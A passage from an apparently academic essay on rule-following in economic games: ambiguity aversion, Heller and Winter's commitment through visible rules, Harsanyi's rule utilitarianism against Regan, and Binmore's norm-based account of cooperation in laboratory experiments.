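In the second game, a and b change places. Suppose everybody plays a in the first game and b in the second. If you group the two games, you learn that people play a in half of the games. In the first game you then expect 2.5 from a and 2 from b, so you play a, and the same reasoning leads you to play b in the second. Your belief is correct on average, so further experience of the same kind will not change it. But if you had kept separate records, you would know that others always play a in the first game, and you could get 4 instead of 3 by playing b.

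Jehiel's players are wrong only about what others will do, and such mistakes cannot explain the behaviour that puzzles economists most. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so no belief about the other player could make cooperation the better choice. In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last and has no one's behaviour left to predict. Samuelson's theory is better suited to explaining why responders refuse offers, because his players can take a model, including its way of choosing, from one kind of interaction and apply it to another.

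### Payoffs that combine

The formula for V(r) values each situation separately and then averages the results. This is a mistake if the person cares about the combined total from several situations. Halevy and Feltkamp use this point to explain a well-known puzzle about uncertainty.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. People win a prize if they guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. If they thought the second urn had fewer red balls than black, they should prefer it when betting on black, so no single estimate of its contents can explain their preference. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, or uncertainty aversion.

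Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people are following a rule that suits decisions with several linked risks. A person who buys a used car risks having to repair the engine, the transmission and other parts. If the previous owner neglected the car, all of these parts are more likely to fail.

Suppose a person must make two bets on red, each paying 1 if it wins. They can make both on an urn that is half red and half black, or both on an urn that is equally likely to be all red or all black. Each ball goes back into its urn after the draw.

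| Total winnings | 50/50 urn | All-red or all-black urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| **Average winnings** | 1 | 1 |
| **Average square root of winnings** | 0.854 | 0.707 |

The average winnings are the same, but they are more spread out with the second urn, where the two bets win or lose together. A risk-averse person dislikes the extra spread. The square root represents such a person's utility because it gives less weight to the second unit of winnings than to the first. For a single bet, the urns are equally good, with an expected utility of 0.5 each. Halevy and Feltkamp reach the same ranking with a less extreme unknown urn, in which every mixture of colours is equally likely. They add that, because the urns tie on a single bet, even a small chance of linked bets makes the 50/50 urn the better choice.

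The rule can still lead to a worse choice. With two bets, the same person would prefer an urn with only 45 red balls, which has an expected utility of about 0.78, to the all-red or all-black urn. If they follow this preference when there is only one bet, they reduce their chance of winning from 50% to 45% and get nothing in return. Halevy and Feltkamp do not claim to justify this, and write that applying the rule to a single draw may come from bounded rationality or be "just irrational".

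Their argument also depends on which rules are available. In a footnote, they concede that someone facing repeated draws could alternate between colours. In the example, a person who bets once on red and once on black from the all-red or all-black urn is certain to win exactly 1, which is better than either option in the table, so ambiguity aversion is then the wrong rule. The explanation works best for decisions like buying a car, where people cannot hedge by betting that the engine will work and the transmission will fail.

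Another rule could produce the same behaviour. Stephen Morris argued that people are used to dealing with others who know more than they do, so they are wary of bets on an urn that the experimenter may know more about. Halevy and Feltkamp reply that this shouldn't matter when people can bet on either colour. They also propose a test with a third urn that is either all red or all black, decided by a lottery with known odds. People who follow Halevy and Feltkamp's rule should prefer the 50/50 urn to this one even though nobody is hiding anything, while a rival theory predicts indifference. In a separate experiment, Halevy found strong support for both patterns, in different people. Linked risks may therefore explain some people's ambiguity aversion, but probably not everyone's.

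### When the environment has changed

In all these cases, the rule leads to some bad acts but is still the best one available. A person who knew the environment and could choose again would choose the same rule. But a rule can also lead to bad acts because the environment has changed. If situation B in the first example rises from 5% of cases to 50%, "always x" earns 5 while checking earns 7.5. Someone who still chooses x is following a rule that used to be best, which explains their behaviour but does not justify it.

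The same refusal of $20 could be of either kind. For someone who bargains mostly with people they will meet again, it may be an acceptable loss from following a rule that works well overall, if making an exception for anonymous games would cost more than the two cents per offer it would gain. For someone who now trades all day with anonymous strangers, it would be an expensive habit left over from an earlier environment. A situation that never arises adds nothing to V(r), however badly the rule would do there, so the best rule for one environment can be disastrous in a new one.

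## Can a rule pay because other people can see it?

A rule can also do better than case-by-case choice because other people know about it and treat its user differently. Suppose a man selling a used car tells buyers that he never bargains. If they believe him, they have no reason to offer less than the advertised price. He will sometimes lose a sale he would gladly have made at a lower price, but he could lose more if buyers learned that he gives in whenever he needs the money.

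The rule can help this seller even if he has a good memory, is experienced and is good at arithmetic. Heller and Winter, who use a similar example, published their theory of such rules in 2016. They study rules that commit a person across many games at once, whereas economists since Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had studied commitment within one game at a time.

### Choosing which games to treat alike

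The model starts with several two-player games, each with a known probability. In the first stage, each player decides which games to treat alike. A player can put all the games in one group, keep every game separate, or do something in between. In the second stage, chance picks a game. Each player learns which of their own groups the game belongs to and how the other player has grouped the games, and then acts. The only restriction is that a player must act the same way in every game within a group.

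In a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two stages together, neither player can gain by grouping the games differently, given how the other would respond, or by acting differently once both have grouped them. Heller and Winter call the equilibrium act-rational if both players keep all the games separate, and non-act-rational if, in at least one game, a player could have done better with a different act.

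A player who groups two games may know that they differ. The car seller knows whether he is short of money, but he doesn't let that affect his price. Jehiel's players, by contrast, group games because they know too little about each one.

Heller and Winter attribute the optimising in both stages to cultural learning, so nobody has to calculate the optimum. People mostly follow the groupings and habits they have inherited, somebody occasionally tries a new one, and the more successful ones spread. Heller and Winter don't model this process directly but assume that it leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and they acknowledge that some evolutionary processes do not.

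### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Their first example has two equally likely games, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, which is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Here are Ann's payoffs, and Bob's are symmetrical.

| | Dilemma, Bob cooperates | Dilemma, Bob defects | Stag hunt, Bob cooperates | Stag hunt, Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
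| **Ann defects** | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 |

The games differ only in what Ann gets if she defects while Bob cooperates. In the dilemma she gets half a point more than she would by cooperating, and in the stag hunt half a point less. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt but not of the dilemma.

If Ann and Bob treat the games separately, they both defect in the dilemma and get 1. They can get at most 9 in the stag hunt, so they average at most 5. If they treat the games alike and cooperate in both, they get 9 every time.

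Suppose Ann still treats the games alike but switches to defecting. While Bob cooperates, she gets 9.5 in the dilemma and 8.5 in the stag hunt, an average of 9. This equals her average from cooperating, so she has only just enough incentive to cooperate. If the dilemma made up 51% of the games instead of half, defecting would average 9.01 and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

If Bob didn't notice, Ann would average 9.25 by defecting only in the dilemma, a quarter of a point more than by cooperating in both games. But in this model Bob sees that she now treats the two games differently. He still treats them alike, and he knows that she will defect in the dilemma. Even if she went on cooperating in the stag hunt, he would average 4.75 by defecting in both games and 4.5 by cooperating in both, so he defects. Ann expects this and defects in the stag hunt too. They both end up with 1, which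 for Ann is 8 points less than before.

The same reasoning makes it hard for the rule to get started. Suppose everybody separates the games, cooperates in the stag hunt and averages 5. If one person starts treating the games alike, they will defect in both, for the same reason as Bob, and so will everybody who meets them. That person's average falls from 5 to 1. Heller and Winter's example therefore shows how a cooperative rule could last once common, but not how it could spread from a single person.

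Another of their examples resembles an exchange of favours. Ann and Bob face one of three equally likely opportunities, and nothing happens unless both agree. In the first, Ann gains 5 and Bob loses 1. In the second, Bob gains 5 and Ann loses 1. In the third, each loses 5. If they decide case by case, whoever would lose refuses, so they never trade. If both agree whenever the total gain is positive, each gains 4/3 on average.

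### When case-by-case choice cannot last

In some environments, no act-rational equilibrium exists. To illustrate Heller and Winter's numbers, suppose a seller makes two equally common kinds of deal. Each kind has a trick that works there but backfires in the other. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer is wary |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is honest** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
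| **Seller uses the right trick** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Seller uses the wrong trick** | 7, 0 | −2, 1 |

A seller who treats the two kinds of deal separately always uses the trick that suits each kind, because it earns one point more than honesty whatever the buyer does. Buyers expect this and are wary, so everybody gets 1 point.

Suppose buyers can see that the seller treats all deals alike. Any trick will be the wrong one half the time, so it earns an average of 8.5 against a trusting buyer, where honesty earns 9, and −0.5 against a wary buyer, where honesty earns 0. Honesty is then the seller's best choice, so buyers trust the seller and both sides get 9. A single seller gains by visibly treating all deals alike even if no other seller does, so case-by-case choice cannot be an equilibrium. The result holds as long as each kind of deal makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the total.

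The seller gains from committing to honesty before the buyer decides whether to trust. Heller and Winter show that this kind of advantage can rule out act-rational equilibria. An environment has an act-rational equilibrium if every game in it has an equilibrium in which neither player could do better by publicly committing first. For any game without such an equilibrium, they can construct an environment that includes it but has no act-rational equilibrium, even though commitment doesn't help in any of the other games.

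However, an act-rational equilibrium need not be the only one. Committing first gives no advantage in the dilemma or in the stag hunt above, yet treating the two games alike is also an equilibrium, with much higher payoffs. Rules are less useful in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In those games, rules cannot raise any player's average payoff, and an equilibrium in which someone makes a poor choice cannot survive if there is any chance that a player could abandon a rule unnoticed.

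Heller and Winter infer that Nash equilibrium should predict behaviour best in games where committing first gives no advantage. They cite experiments on games of pure conflict and of coordination, and a study of professional tennis players. But the professionals' years of practice could explain the tennis result without any theory of rules. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma fits the prediction poorly, because about half of people cooperate the first time they play even though committing first doesn't help.

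### Treating all bargaining alike

Heller and Winter apply the same idea to the ultimatum game. Two people must divide a dollar. Half of their negotiations last one round and half last two. A one-round negotiation is an ultimatum game. In a two-round negotiation, a responder who refuses can make a counteroffer, and if the proposer rejects the counteroffer, both get nothing.

If the players take account of the number of rounds, the proposer keeps the whole dollar in the one-round game. In the two-round game, the responder can refuse any offer in the first round and then demand the whole dollar in the second. Each player averages 50 cents across the two games.

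If both players instead ignore the number of rounds, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing half the time and a dollar half the time, which also averages 50 cents. The responder therefore refuses anything less than 50 cents, so the proposer offers 50 cents. A slightly risk-averse responder accepts a little less than half, which is close to the usual offer in experiments.

This explains why responders might be prepared to refuse low offers. But some responders in the laboratory actually refuse them, which never happens in this equilibrium because nobody makes a low offer. Heller and Winter also acknowledge that players in experiments do change their behaviour when the number of rounds changes, though by much less than subgame perfection predicts. And the rule does no better than case-by-case bargaining, since both players average 50 cents either way.

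### Preferences that other people can see

Economists had already used visibility to explain how tastes could evolve. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but natural selection depends on their material payoffs, meaning what helps them survive and reproduce.

A responder may hate unfair offers so much that they would rather have nothing than accept one. If proposers can see this, they offer more, and the responder earns more than someone who wants only money. Anger can therefore spread because of its material benefits. Heller and Winter's responder, by contrast, wants only money but doesn't treat one-round games separately from other games. A proposer who can see either trait has the same reason to make a better offer.

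In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied randomly matched players who always, never or sometimes see each other's preferences. When players always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everybody defects and gets 200 points, while mutual cooperation would give each player 500. A few newcomers who cooperate only with each other would get 500 when matched together and 200 otherwise, so their numbers would grow. But when players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, which in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

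Visibility matters in another way if people can choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it covers how preferences affect who meets whom. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* recounts a related point that the economist Gordon Tullock made in 1985. People who are free to leave an exploitative partner have a reason to cooperate and to advertise that they do, although cheats have the same reason to advertise themselves as cooperators.

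In *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* (2016), Rtischev assumed that even honest communication slightly lowers payoffs, both for an agent who reads another's disposition and for one who makes its own readable. Leaders move first, and some of them accept this loss to read the responders. Responders can make a readable commitment to a rule, or stay unreadable and choose the best act when their turn comes.

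If every responder were readable and committed to the same rule, a leader could save the cost of reading by assuming the rule. But once leaders stopped reading, responders could save the cost of being readable and start choosing act by act. The only stable uniform population therefore consists of leaders who don't read and unreadable, act-rational responders. Readers and rule-followers can survive in a mixed population, but their shares keep rising and falling.

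A few proposers who read responders can support a large number of responders who follow rules. Suppose two players divide $100 in whole dollars in an ultimatum game, and reading and being readable each cost 49 cents. By Rtischev's formulas, the shares of players using each strategy circle around a point where one proposer in 200 reads responders, and 199 responders in 200 make readable commitments to refuse anything below $99. Most proposers offer $99 without reading the responder. The usual offer is about 40%, so visible commitment cannot fully explain behaviour in the ultimatum game.

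Rtischev finds a more attractive result in the trust game, where an investor can hand money to a responder, who makes it grow and then decides how much to return. Without readable commitments, investors hand over nothing. In the mixed population, most investors hand over everything, and investors and responders both do better on average, although some responders keep all the money.

### Can people really see each other's rules?

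The game theorist Ken Binmore, who explains cooperation through social norms instead, thinks theories of this kind rely on a mistake, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006). His targets include the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions reveal people's dispositions, and the philosopher David Gauthier, whose theory of morality relied on dispositions being readable. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and adds that anyone who opens a newspaper will find "innumerable accounts of successful deceit".

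Heller and Winter's results depend on visibility. If players can never see how others group their games, only act-rational equilibria remain. In the dilemma and the stag hunt, Ann could defect only in the dilemma and get her 9.25 without Bob finding out. Bob could do the same, and cooperation in the dilemma would disappear.

But Bob doesn't have to find out every time Ann abandons her rule. When he doesn't, she gains a quarter of a point on average. When he does, he defects in both games. Ann then loses 8 points in the dilemma and 9 in the stag hunt, where she cooperates because she doesn't know he has found out. That is an average loss of 8.5 points, so the rule survives if Bob finds out at least one time in 35. Buyers have to notice dishonesty more often, because a seller who secretly starts using tricks gains 1 point when the buyer doesn't notice and loses 8 when the buyer does. On these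 payoffs, honesty survives if buyers notice at least one time in nine. Heller and Winter give a slightly stricter figure of one in eight.

The ultimatum example is much more fragile. A responder who secretly takes the number of rounds into account can accept 50 cents in the one-round game and hold out for the whole dollar in the two-round game, which averages 75 cents. If the proposer notices, the responder still averages 50 cents. The responder therefore loses nothing by trying, and the equilibrium fails if there is any chance of escaping notice. Heller and Winter acknowledge this weakness, which affects the behaviour that most needs explaining, and leave the repair to future research.

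These calculations also leave out the kind of deceit Binmore has in mind, in which a skilled liar persuades others that they follow a different rule from their real one. Bob either learns the truth about Ann or learns nothing. Rtischev acknowledges the same gap and suggests that a more general model should let people display false preferences.

Binmore's newspapers can't show how often deceit works, because they rarely report the lies that fail. Heller and Winter cite a 2014 study by Salomon Israel, Einav Hart and Winter, which suggests that people who watch players talk for 30 seconds before a game can predict their choices better than chance. This is modest evidence, because although one in 35 is a low threshold, observers who do slightly better than chance may also misjudge many honest people. In an experiment that Rtischev describes, people in a trust game could send a message to an anonymous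 partner before the last round. Some apologised or explained their intentions, and on average these messages won them more trust. This shows that people respond to what others say about themselves, so liars can benefit from such messages too.

People can judge others by what they have done as well as by how they look or talk. A used-car buyer might say she never deals with sellers who won't compromise, and mention earlier negotiations that broke down for this reason. Past conduct is harder to fake than a sincere expression. But if other people will hear about a refusal, refusing may simply be the best act. Reputation doesn't explain why people fail to make an exception when nobody will find out.

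Some rules are visible because following them requires sacrifice or is public. Heller and Winter suggest that Jewish dietary laws commit people to socialising within their community, since eating together is an important part of social life. They think a complete ban on eating with outsiders would have been too burdensome to survive. An observant Jew also refuses to work on the Sabbath whatever the financial loss, and religious clothing helps make such commitments credible. Heller and Winter say people rarely use these customs to deceive, though they offer no data on this.

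Professional and commercial rules can work in a similar way. A craftsman may refuse to do half a job for half the price because it would be unprofessional, and a chain store may reject a late return, even in exceptional circumstances, because it is against company policy. Customers can check a published policy far more easily than judge a stranger's character. These examples make a good case that visible rules can benefit those who follow them, but the situations are very different from that of a responder alone in a laboratory cubicle.

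Proposers may not need to predict how an individual responder will behave if they know what people in their society usually do. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran ultimatum games in four countries in 1991. According to Heller and Winter, responders' minimum acceptable offers were substantially lower in Israel and Japan than in Slovenia and the United States, and proposers seemed to know what to expect in their own country. But when proposers respond to the general custom, a responder who secretly accepts low offers gets the same offers as everyone else and keeps money that others would refuse. Each refusal helps maintain a custom that benefits all responders, but the person who refuses bears the whole cost.

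## What does Harsanyi's argument for rules add?

The economist John Harsanyi treated it as a moral question when a person's own interest conflicts with a custom that benefits the group. He looked for the rule that would be best for society if every morally motivated person followed it, whereas Aumann, who compared his own idea to rule utilitarianism, looks for the rule that is best for the person who follows it.

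Harsanyi used "best for society" to mean the highest social utility, which he defined as the average utility of everybody in the society. He arrived at the average by imagining someone who must choose between two societies and has the same chance of ending up in any position in either one. If that person maximises expected utility, they will choose the society with the higher average. The calculation is like the one for V(r), the value of a rule, except that it averages over people's positions instead of over situations.

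### The same goal, different options

In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), Harsanyi gives the standard definitions. An act utilitarian does whatever will produce the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations.

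W(a, b, c) is the social utility that results when one utilitarian follows rule a, all the other utilitarians follow rule b, and everybody else does c. An act utilitarian takes b and c as given and chooses only their own rule, a, to maximize W(a, b, c). A rule utilitarian takes only c as given and chooses, for all rule utilitarians at once, the single rule r that maximizes W(r, r, c).

An example from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows why this matters. Ann and Bob each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers are the total good that results.

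| | Bob pushes | Bob does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Two act utilitarians may both push and produce 10. But if neither pushes, they produce only 6, and neither can do more good by pushing alone. Two rule utilitarians compare only the cases in which both do the same thing, so they choose 10 over 6 and both push.

Rules make no such difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version described earlier, two cooperators get 1,000 points between them, a cooperator and a defector get 690, and two defectors get 400. If points measure utility, an act utilitarian, who wants the largest total, cooperates whatever the other player does. In the public goods game, every dollar put in the pot becomes two, so an act utilitarian gives everything. Caring about others as much as oneself is therefore enough to explain cooperation in these games,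 without any rule.

### A vote that needs everybody

Harsanyi used voting to show how rules help people coordinate. In one case, 1,000 people support a measure, 800 others will vote against it, and voting is a minor inconvenience. An act utilitarian's vote matters only if exactly 800 other supporters vote, which is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians choose between everybody voting and nobody voting, so they all vote and the measure passes with 199 more votes than it needs. If the rule could have each supporter vote with a probability of 85%, the measure would almost certainly pass and about 150 people could stay at home.

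In a more extreme case from 1980, all 1,000 voters favour the measure, but it passes only if every one of them votes. Harsanyi argued that an act utilitarian would vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 would, and that the measure would therefore probably fail.

In *Consequentialism and voting*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2014) calculated the outcomes, assuming that voting takes 1 unit of utility from each person who votes and that the measure is worth 2,000 units in total. The table shows the group's total utility, depending on what one voter does.

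| | All 999 others vote | Only 998 others vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | 1,000 | −999 |
| **Stays at home** | −999 | −998 |

Voting gains 1,999 if all the others vote and loses 1 if they don't. An act utilitarian should therefore vote if the chance that all the others will vote is more than 1 in 2,000, which is far lower than the chance needed to be reasonably sure that they will.

Schwarz is right about the threshold, but it is more demanding than it looks. If the others decide independently, the chance that all 999 vote reaches 1 in 2,000 only if each is at least 99.24% likely to vote. If each is only 99% likely to, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so an act utilitarian stays at home.

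A commenter on the post pointed out that the vote has several equilibria. Everybody votes if they all expect the others to, and nobody votes if they all expect the others to stay at home. In a third equilibrium, each person votes with a probability of exactly the threshold, 99.24%. This is the worst of the three, because nearly everybody takes the trouble to vote and the measure passes only about one time in 2,000. People vote less in this equilibrium when the measure is more valuable, so if it were worth 2 million units, the probability of each person voting would be 98.6%.

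Schwarz replied that he was tempted to require rational people to aim for the best equilibrium, but he conceded that standard decision theory does not require this. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians aim for that equilibrium by definition, since they choose for the whole group.

Schwarz also warned that a rule of always voting can waste everybody's effort. With these numbers, the group does better to stay at home if the chance that at least one person will fail to arrive is more than one-half. But act utilitarians can waste their effort in the same way. Suppose that each person who tries to vote arrives 99.5% of the time. If everybody tries, the measure passes less than once in a hundred attempts, and the group loses more than 980 units on average. Yet an act utilitarian who expects the others to try should try too, because the chance that they will all arrive is about 1 in 150, well above the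 threshold for trying. Rule utilitarians who knew how often people failed to arrive would all stay at home.

A self-interested person cannot gain this advantage by adopting a rule, because doing so settles only that person's own vote, however good it would be for everybody to follow the rule. If the voters share the benefit equally, each gains 2 units from the measure and loses 1 by voting, so voting is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will vote is more than one-half. "Reasonably sure" is a fair description of that threshold.

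### Promises and harvests

Harsanyi thought rules do more good because they change what people expect, and therefore what they are willing to do. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it does even slightly more good than keeping it. If everybody knew this, they would feel less secure about the future and be less willing to work now for payment later. A rule utilitarian considers what would happen if everybody knew the rule, and so allows exceptions only in rare cases, such as when keeping the promise would cause extreme hardship.

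He defended stable rights in the same way, and property illustrates the argument. Suppose a farmer can grow grain at a cost of 4 in effort. The grain is worth 10 to the farmer and 12 to a hungrier neighbour. After the harvest, moving the grain to the neighbour raises the total by 2, so an act-utilitarian official takes it. A self-interested farmer who expects this plants nothing, and the total is 0. If the official always leaves the harvest alone, the farmer plants and the total is 6. If the official always gives half to the neighbour, the farmer keeps grain worth 5 and still gains 1, the neighbour gains 6, and the total is 7.

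Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, replied that act utilitarians can rely on each other's promises more than Harsanyi allowed. Two friends, Damon and Pythias, agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday. Pythias knows that Damon will stay in bed if he wakes up with a hangover. It is still worth going to the restaurant if Damon is about 50% likely to be there, and their agreement can make him at least that likely to come. A bank or a shop does not know which moral theory its customers believe in. It relies on their reputation and on the law, which influence act utilitarians too.

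Selfish people also respond to these effects, so Aumann's rule follower can get some of the same benefits when others can see how he behaves. If nobody would discover a broken promise, a selfish person may have no reason to keep it, but a rule utilitarian keeps it because the best rule for everybody requires it.

This could matter in the ultimatum game. An act utilitarian accepts every offer. But a custom of refusing low offers leads to more equal divisions, which may raise average utility because a dollar usually matters more to someone with less. Suppose each player's utility is the square root of the dollars they receive in a $40 game. A split of 39 to 1 gives an average of 3.62, and a split of 24 to 16 gives 4.45. Even if responders refused 16% of the time, the rate Oosterbeek and colleagues found, the average would still be 3.74.

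But if utility rises in proportion to money, a more equal split adds no utility and every refusal is a pure loss. This assumption is closer to the truth for most people playing for $40, because the money hardly changes how well off they are. Harsanyi's approach therefore supports a custom of refusing starvation wages better than a custom of refusing $5 in a laboratory.

### Exceptions and rule worship

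If a rule does harm in some cases, it seems natural to add exceptions for them. In the 1960s the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons argued that some forms of rule utilitarianism would then collapse into act utilitarianism. "Keep your promises" would become "keep your promises except when breaking one does more good", and the two theories would always recommend the same acts.

Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, rejected this, mainly because of the effects on expectations and incentives. An exception can do good each time somebody uses it and still do harm because people know about it. Taking all the farmer's grain adds 2 to the total after any harvest, but if a rule allows it, there will be no harvest.

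Regan found a different flaw in Lyons's argument, which counts other people's behaviour as part of a person's situation. Suppose Bob pushes his button. If Ann pushes hers too, they are in the same situation, because each faces someone who pushes, but if she doesn't, their situations differ. Ann therefore cannot first identify everyone in her situation and then choose what they should all do, because who is in her situation depends on her choice.

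Rejecting the collapse argument exposes Harsanyi to the opposite objection. If the best rule sometimes requires an act that does less good than another, why should anyone who cares about human welfare obey it then? J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, called such obedience rule worship. Act utilitarians use rules of thumb, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains, but they think people should break them whenever that would do more good.

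Harsanyi accepted that the best rule can require such acts. He saw following it as a rational commitment, whose benefits people would lose if they reconsidered each promise when it came due. His theory also addresses secret breaches, because he assumed that anybody can, in principle, work out which rule is best. If the best rule allowed undetected theft, farmers would know that and plant less, even if they never caught a thief.

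This is a good reason not to adopt such a rule for everybody, but it doesn't fully answer Smart. One person who secretly takes some grain changes neither the rule nor what farmers believe about it. Harsanyi's assumption is also strong, since people learn what rules others follow largely by watching them act.

### When others may not follow the rule

Regan wanted a utilitarian theory to pass two tests. The first is that anyone who follows it does the most good they can, given what other people do. The second is that if everyone follows it, they do the most good they can as a group.

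Act utilitarianism passes the individual test but fails the group test, because Ann and Bob can both follow it and produce 6 instead of 10. A strict rule of always pushing passes the group test, but if Bob ignores the rule, Ann produces 0 by pushing when she could have produced 6.

Harsanyi requires all rule utilitarians to follow the same rule, which prevents one way that conditional rules can fail. Suppose Ann must push only if Bob does, while Bob must always push. They can both comply only by pushing, so these instructions produce 10 if everybody follows them. The same is true if Ann and Bob swap instructions. But if a rule utilitarian may follow any ideal set of instructions, Ann and Bob can each pick the set that gives them the conditional part. Neither then has to push if the other doesn't, and they can end up with 6 again.

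Regan proved that no theory can pass both tests if it judges people only by the acts they perform. To pass the individual test, the theory must require Ann not to push when Bob doesn't, and Bob not to push when Ann doesn't. So if neither pushes, both have done everything the theory requires, yet they produce only 6.

Harsanyi's version handles non-compliance better than the strict rule because it takes the conduct of everyone who isn't a rule utilitarian as given. If Ann knows that Bob isn't one and won't push, she doesn't push either. If she can only guess, and thinks Bob will push only if he is a rule utilitarian, the best shared rule is to push when he is more than 60% likely to be one. This works only if Bob makes a similar guess about her. Regan points out that knowing Bob is sensible and kind isn't enough for Ann, because an act utilitarian can be both.

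Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, addresses this problem in its instructions. People should first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given what everybody else will do. His proof doesn't apply to this theory because it governs how people decide as well as what they do. The difficulty is that each person has to find out who else is following the same instructions, including the instruction to find out. Regan argued that people could do this in principle without circular reasoning, but admitted he had assumed completely unrealistic conditions.

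Harsanyi thought that problems of coordinating without communication were "rather rare and unimportant". Regan saw them in voting, paying taxes and even face-to-face agreements between two people, because each still has to judge whether the other will keep their word.

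## How does Binmore explain cooperation in the laboratory?

Ken Binmore thinks ordinary social norms can coordinate people who mostly look after themselves, whereas Harsanyi's rules coordinate people who want to do good. He thinks these norms also explain why newcomers cooperate in the laboratory. He made this argument in a 2006 reply to critics of his book *Natural Justice* and in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, a commentary on a large study of economic games in small societies.

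Binmore starts from everyday life, in which people deal with the same neighbours, colleagues and shopkeepers again and again. By the folk theorem, such repeated games have many equilibria, so people need some way of settling on one. Binmore sees this as the purpose of social norms. The French drive on the right and the English on the left, and in either country a driver who switches sides alone is worse off. Customs about sharing, helping and punishing work in a similar way, lasting only if nobody gains by abandoning them while everyone else keeps to them.

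An experimenter then presents people with a game they have never seen. Something in the instructions reminds them of a familiar situation, so they follow the norm they would follow there. But the experimenter has removed the future encounters that made the norm worth following. Suppose Ann is used to games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and cooperates until the other player defects. If she cooperates in a one-shot game, she gives up about 100 points and has no later rounds in which to recover them. Her behaviour is part of an equilibrium of the game she usually plays, but not of the one-shot game.

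### The Orma and the harambee

Binmore's best example comes from the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger had 24 of them play a public goods game in groups of four, and gave each player about half a day's wages. She doubled the pot, as in the $10 example earlier. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Orma gave 58% of their money on average. Everyone gave something, and a quarter gave everything.

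When Ensminger described the game to her research assistants, they immediately called it the harambee game, after the village collections for things everybody can use, such as a school or a road. Woodward (2008) notes in *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics* that a harambee was going on at the time. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to a real harambee. Nobody could punish anyone in Ensminger's game, but she suggested that the resemblance might have "cued" the usual behaviour.

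The Orma expect wealthier households to give more to a real harambee, and wealthier players also gave more in the game. Wealth did not affect their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee. A general taste for generosity would not easily explain this contrast. But the evidence is weak, because Henrich and colleagues looked for effects of wealth in twelve sets of results and found one only among the 24 Orma men who played the harambee-like game. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such effect 46% of the time.

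Binmore's theory also needs a way to predict which norm a game will trigger. Grose and Paternotte, in *Social Norms*, object that he relies on the game's similarity to a known situation, although almost any game could trigger a norm. An economist who has already seen the results can usually find some custom that resembles them. This objection largely doesn't apply to the Orma example, because the assistants named the custom as soon as they heard the rules. American or European students seldom give such a clear clue.

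### Does experience erode the norm?

Binmore does not expect people to keep following a borrowed norm if it loses them money. When they play the same one-shot game many times, with a new partner each time, he expects them to move towards an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing, provided that the game is fairly simple, the rewards are large enough to matter, and the players have time for trial and error. In a public goods game, they should end up giving nothing. Binmore cites 1995 surveys of the evidence by John Ledyard and David Sally, and reports that about 90% of people do so.

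The Orma played only once, so their results cannot test this prediction. Much more evidence comes from *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, in which Burton-Chellew and West combined data from 237 public goods games involving 17,940 players. Average contributions began at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

Contributions therefore fall as Binmore predicts, but more slowly than his figure of 90% suggests. At that rate, the average would still be about 27% in the tenth round. If 90% of people gave nothing, the average could be at most 10%, and it would not fall that low until about the seventeenth round. The comparison is rough, because contributions need not fall in a straight line. In some of the games, people stayed in the same group, which gave them a selfish reason to keep others cooperating. Still, 90% looks too high for a typical ten-round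 experiment.

Contributions could fall for a reason other than Binmore's. Many economists think most people are conditional cooperators, who give if others give. On this view, people start out hopeful, meet others who give less, and cut back because they resent it. Burton-Chellew and West argue instead that many people begin unsure how the game works and gradually notice that giving costs them money.

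To test this, Burton-Chellew and West worked out how easily a player could notice the cost of contributing. In the four-person game, a player who gives all $10 instead of nothing loses $5, while the other three can raise that player's payoff by up to $15. So the player's own choice controls 5/(5 + 15), or 25%, of the range of payoffs. This share is larger in smaller groups, and when players get back less of each dollar they give. If people learn from their own payoffs, contributions should fall faster when the share is larger, and they did. A simple model of resentment at others' low contributions does not predict this pattern, and none of the more elaborate versions they tried fitted the data as well as learning from payoffs.

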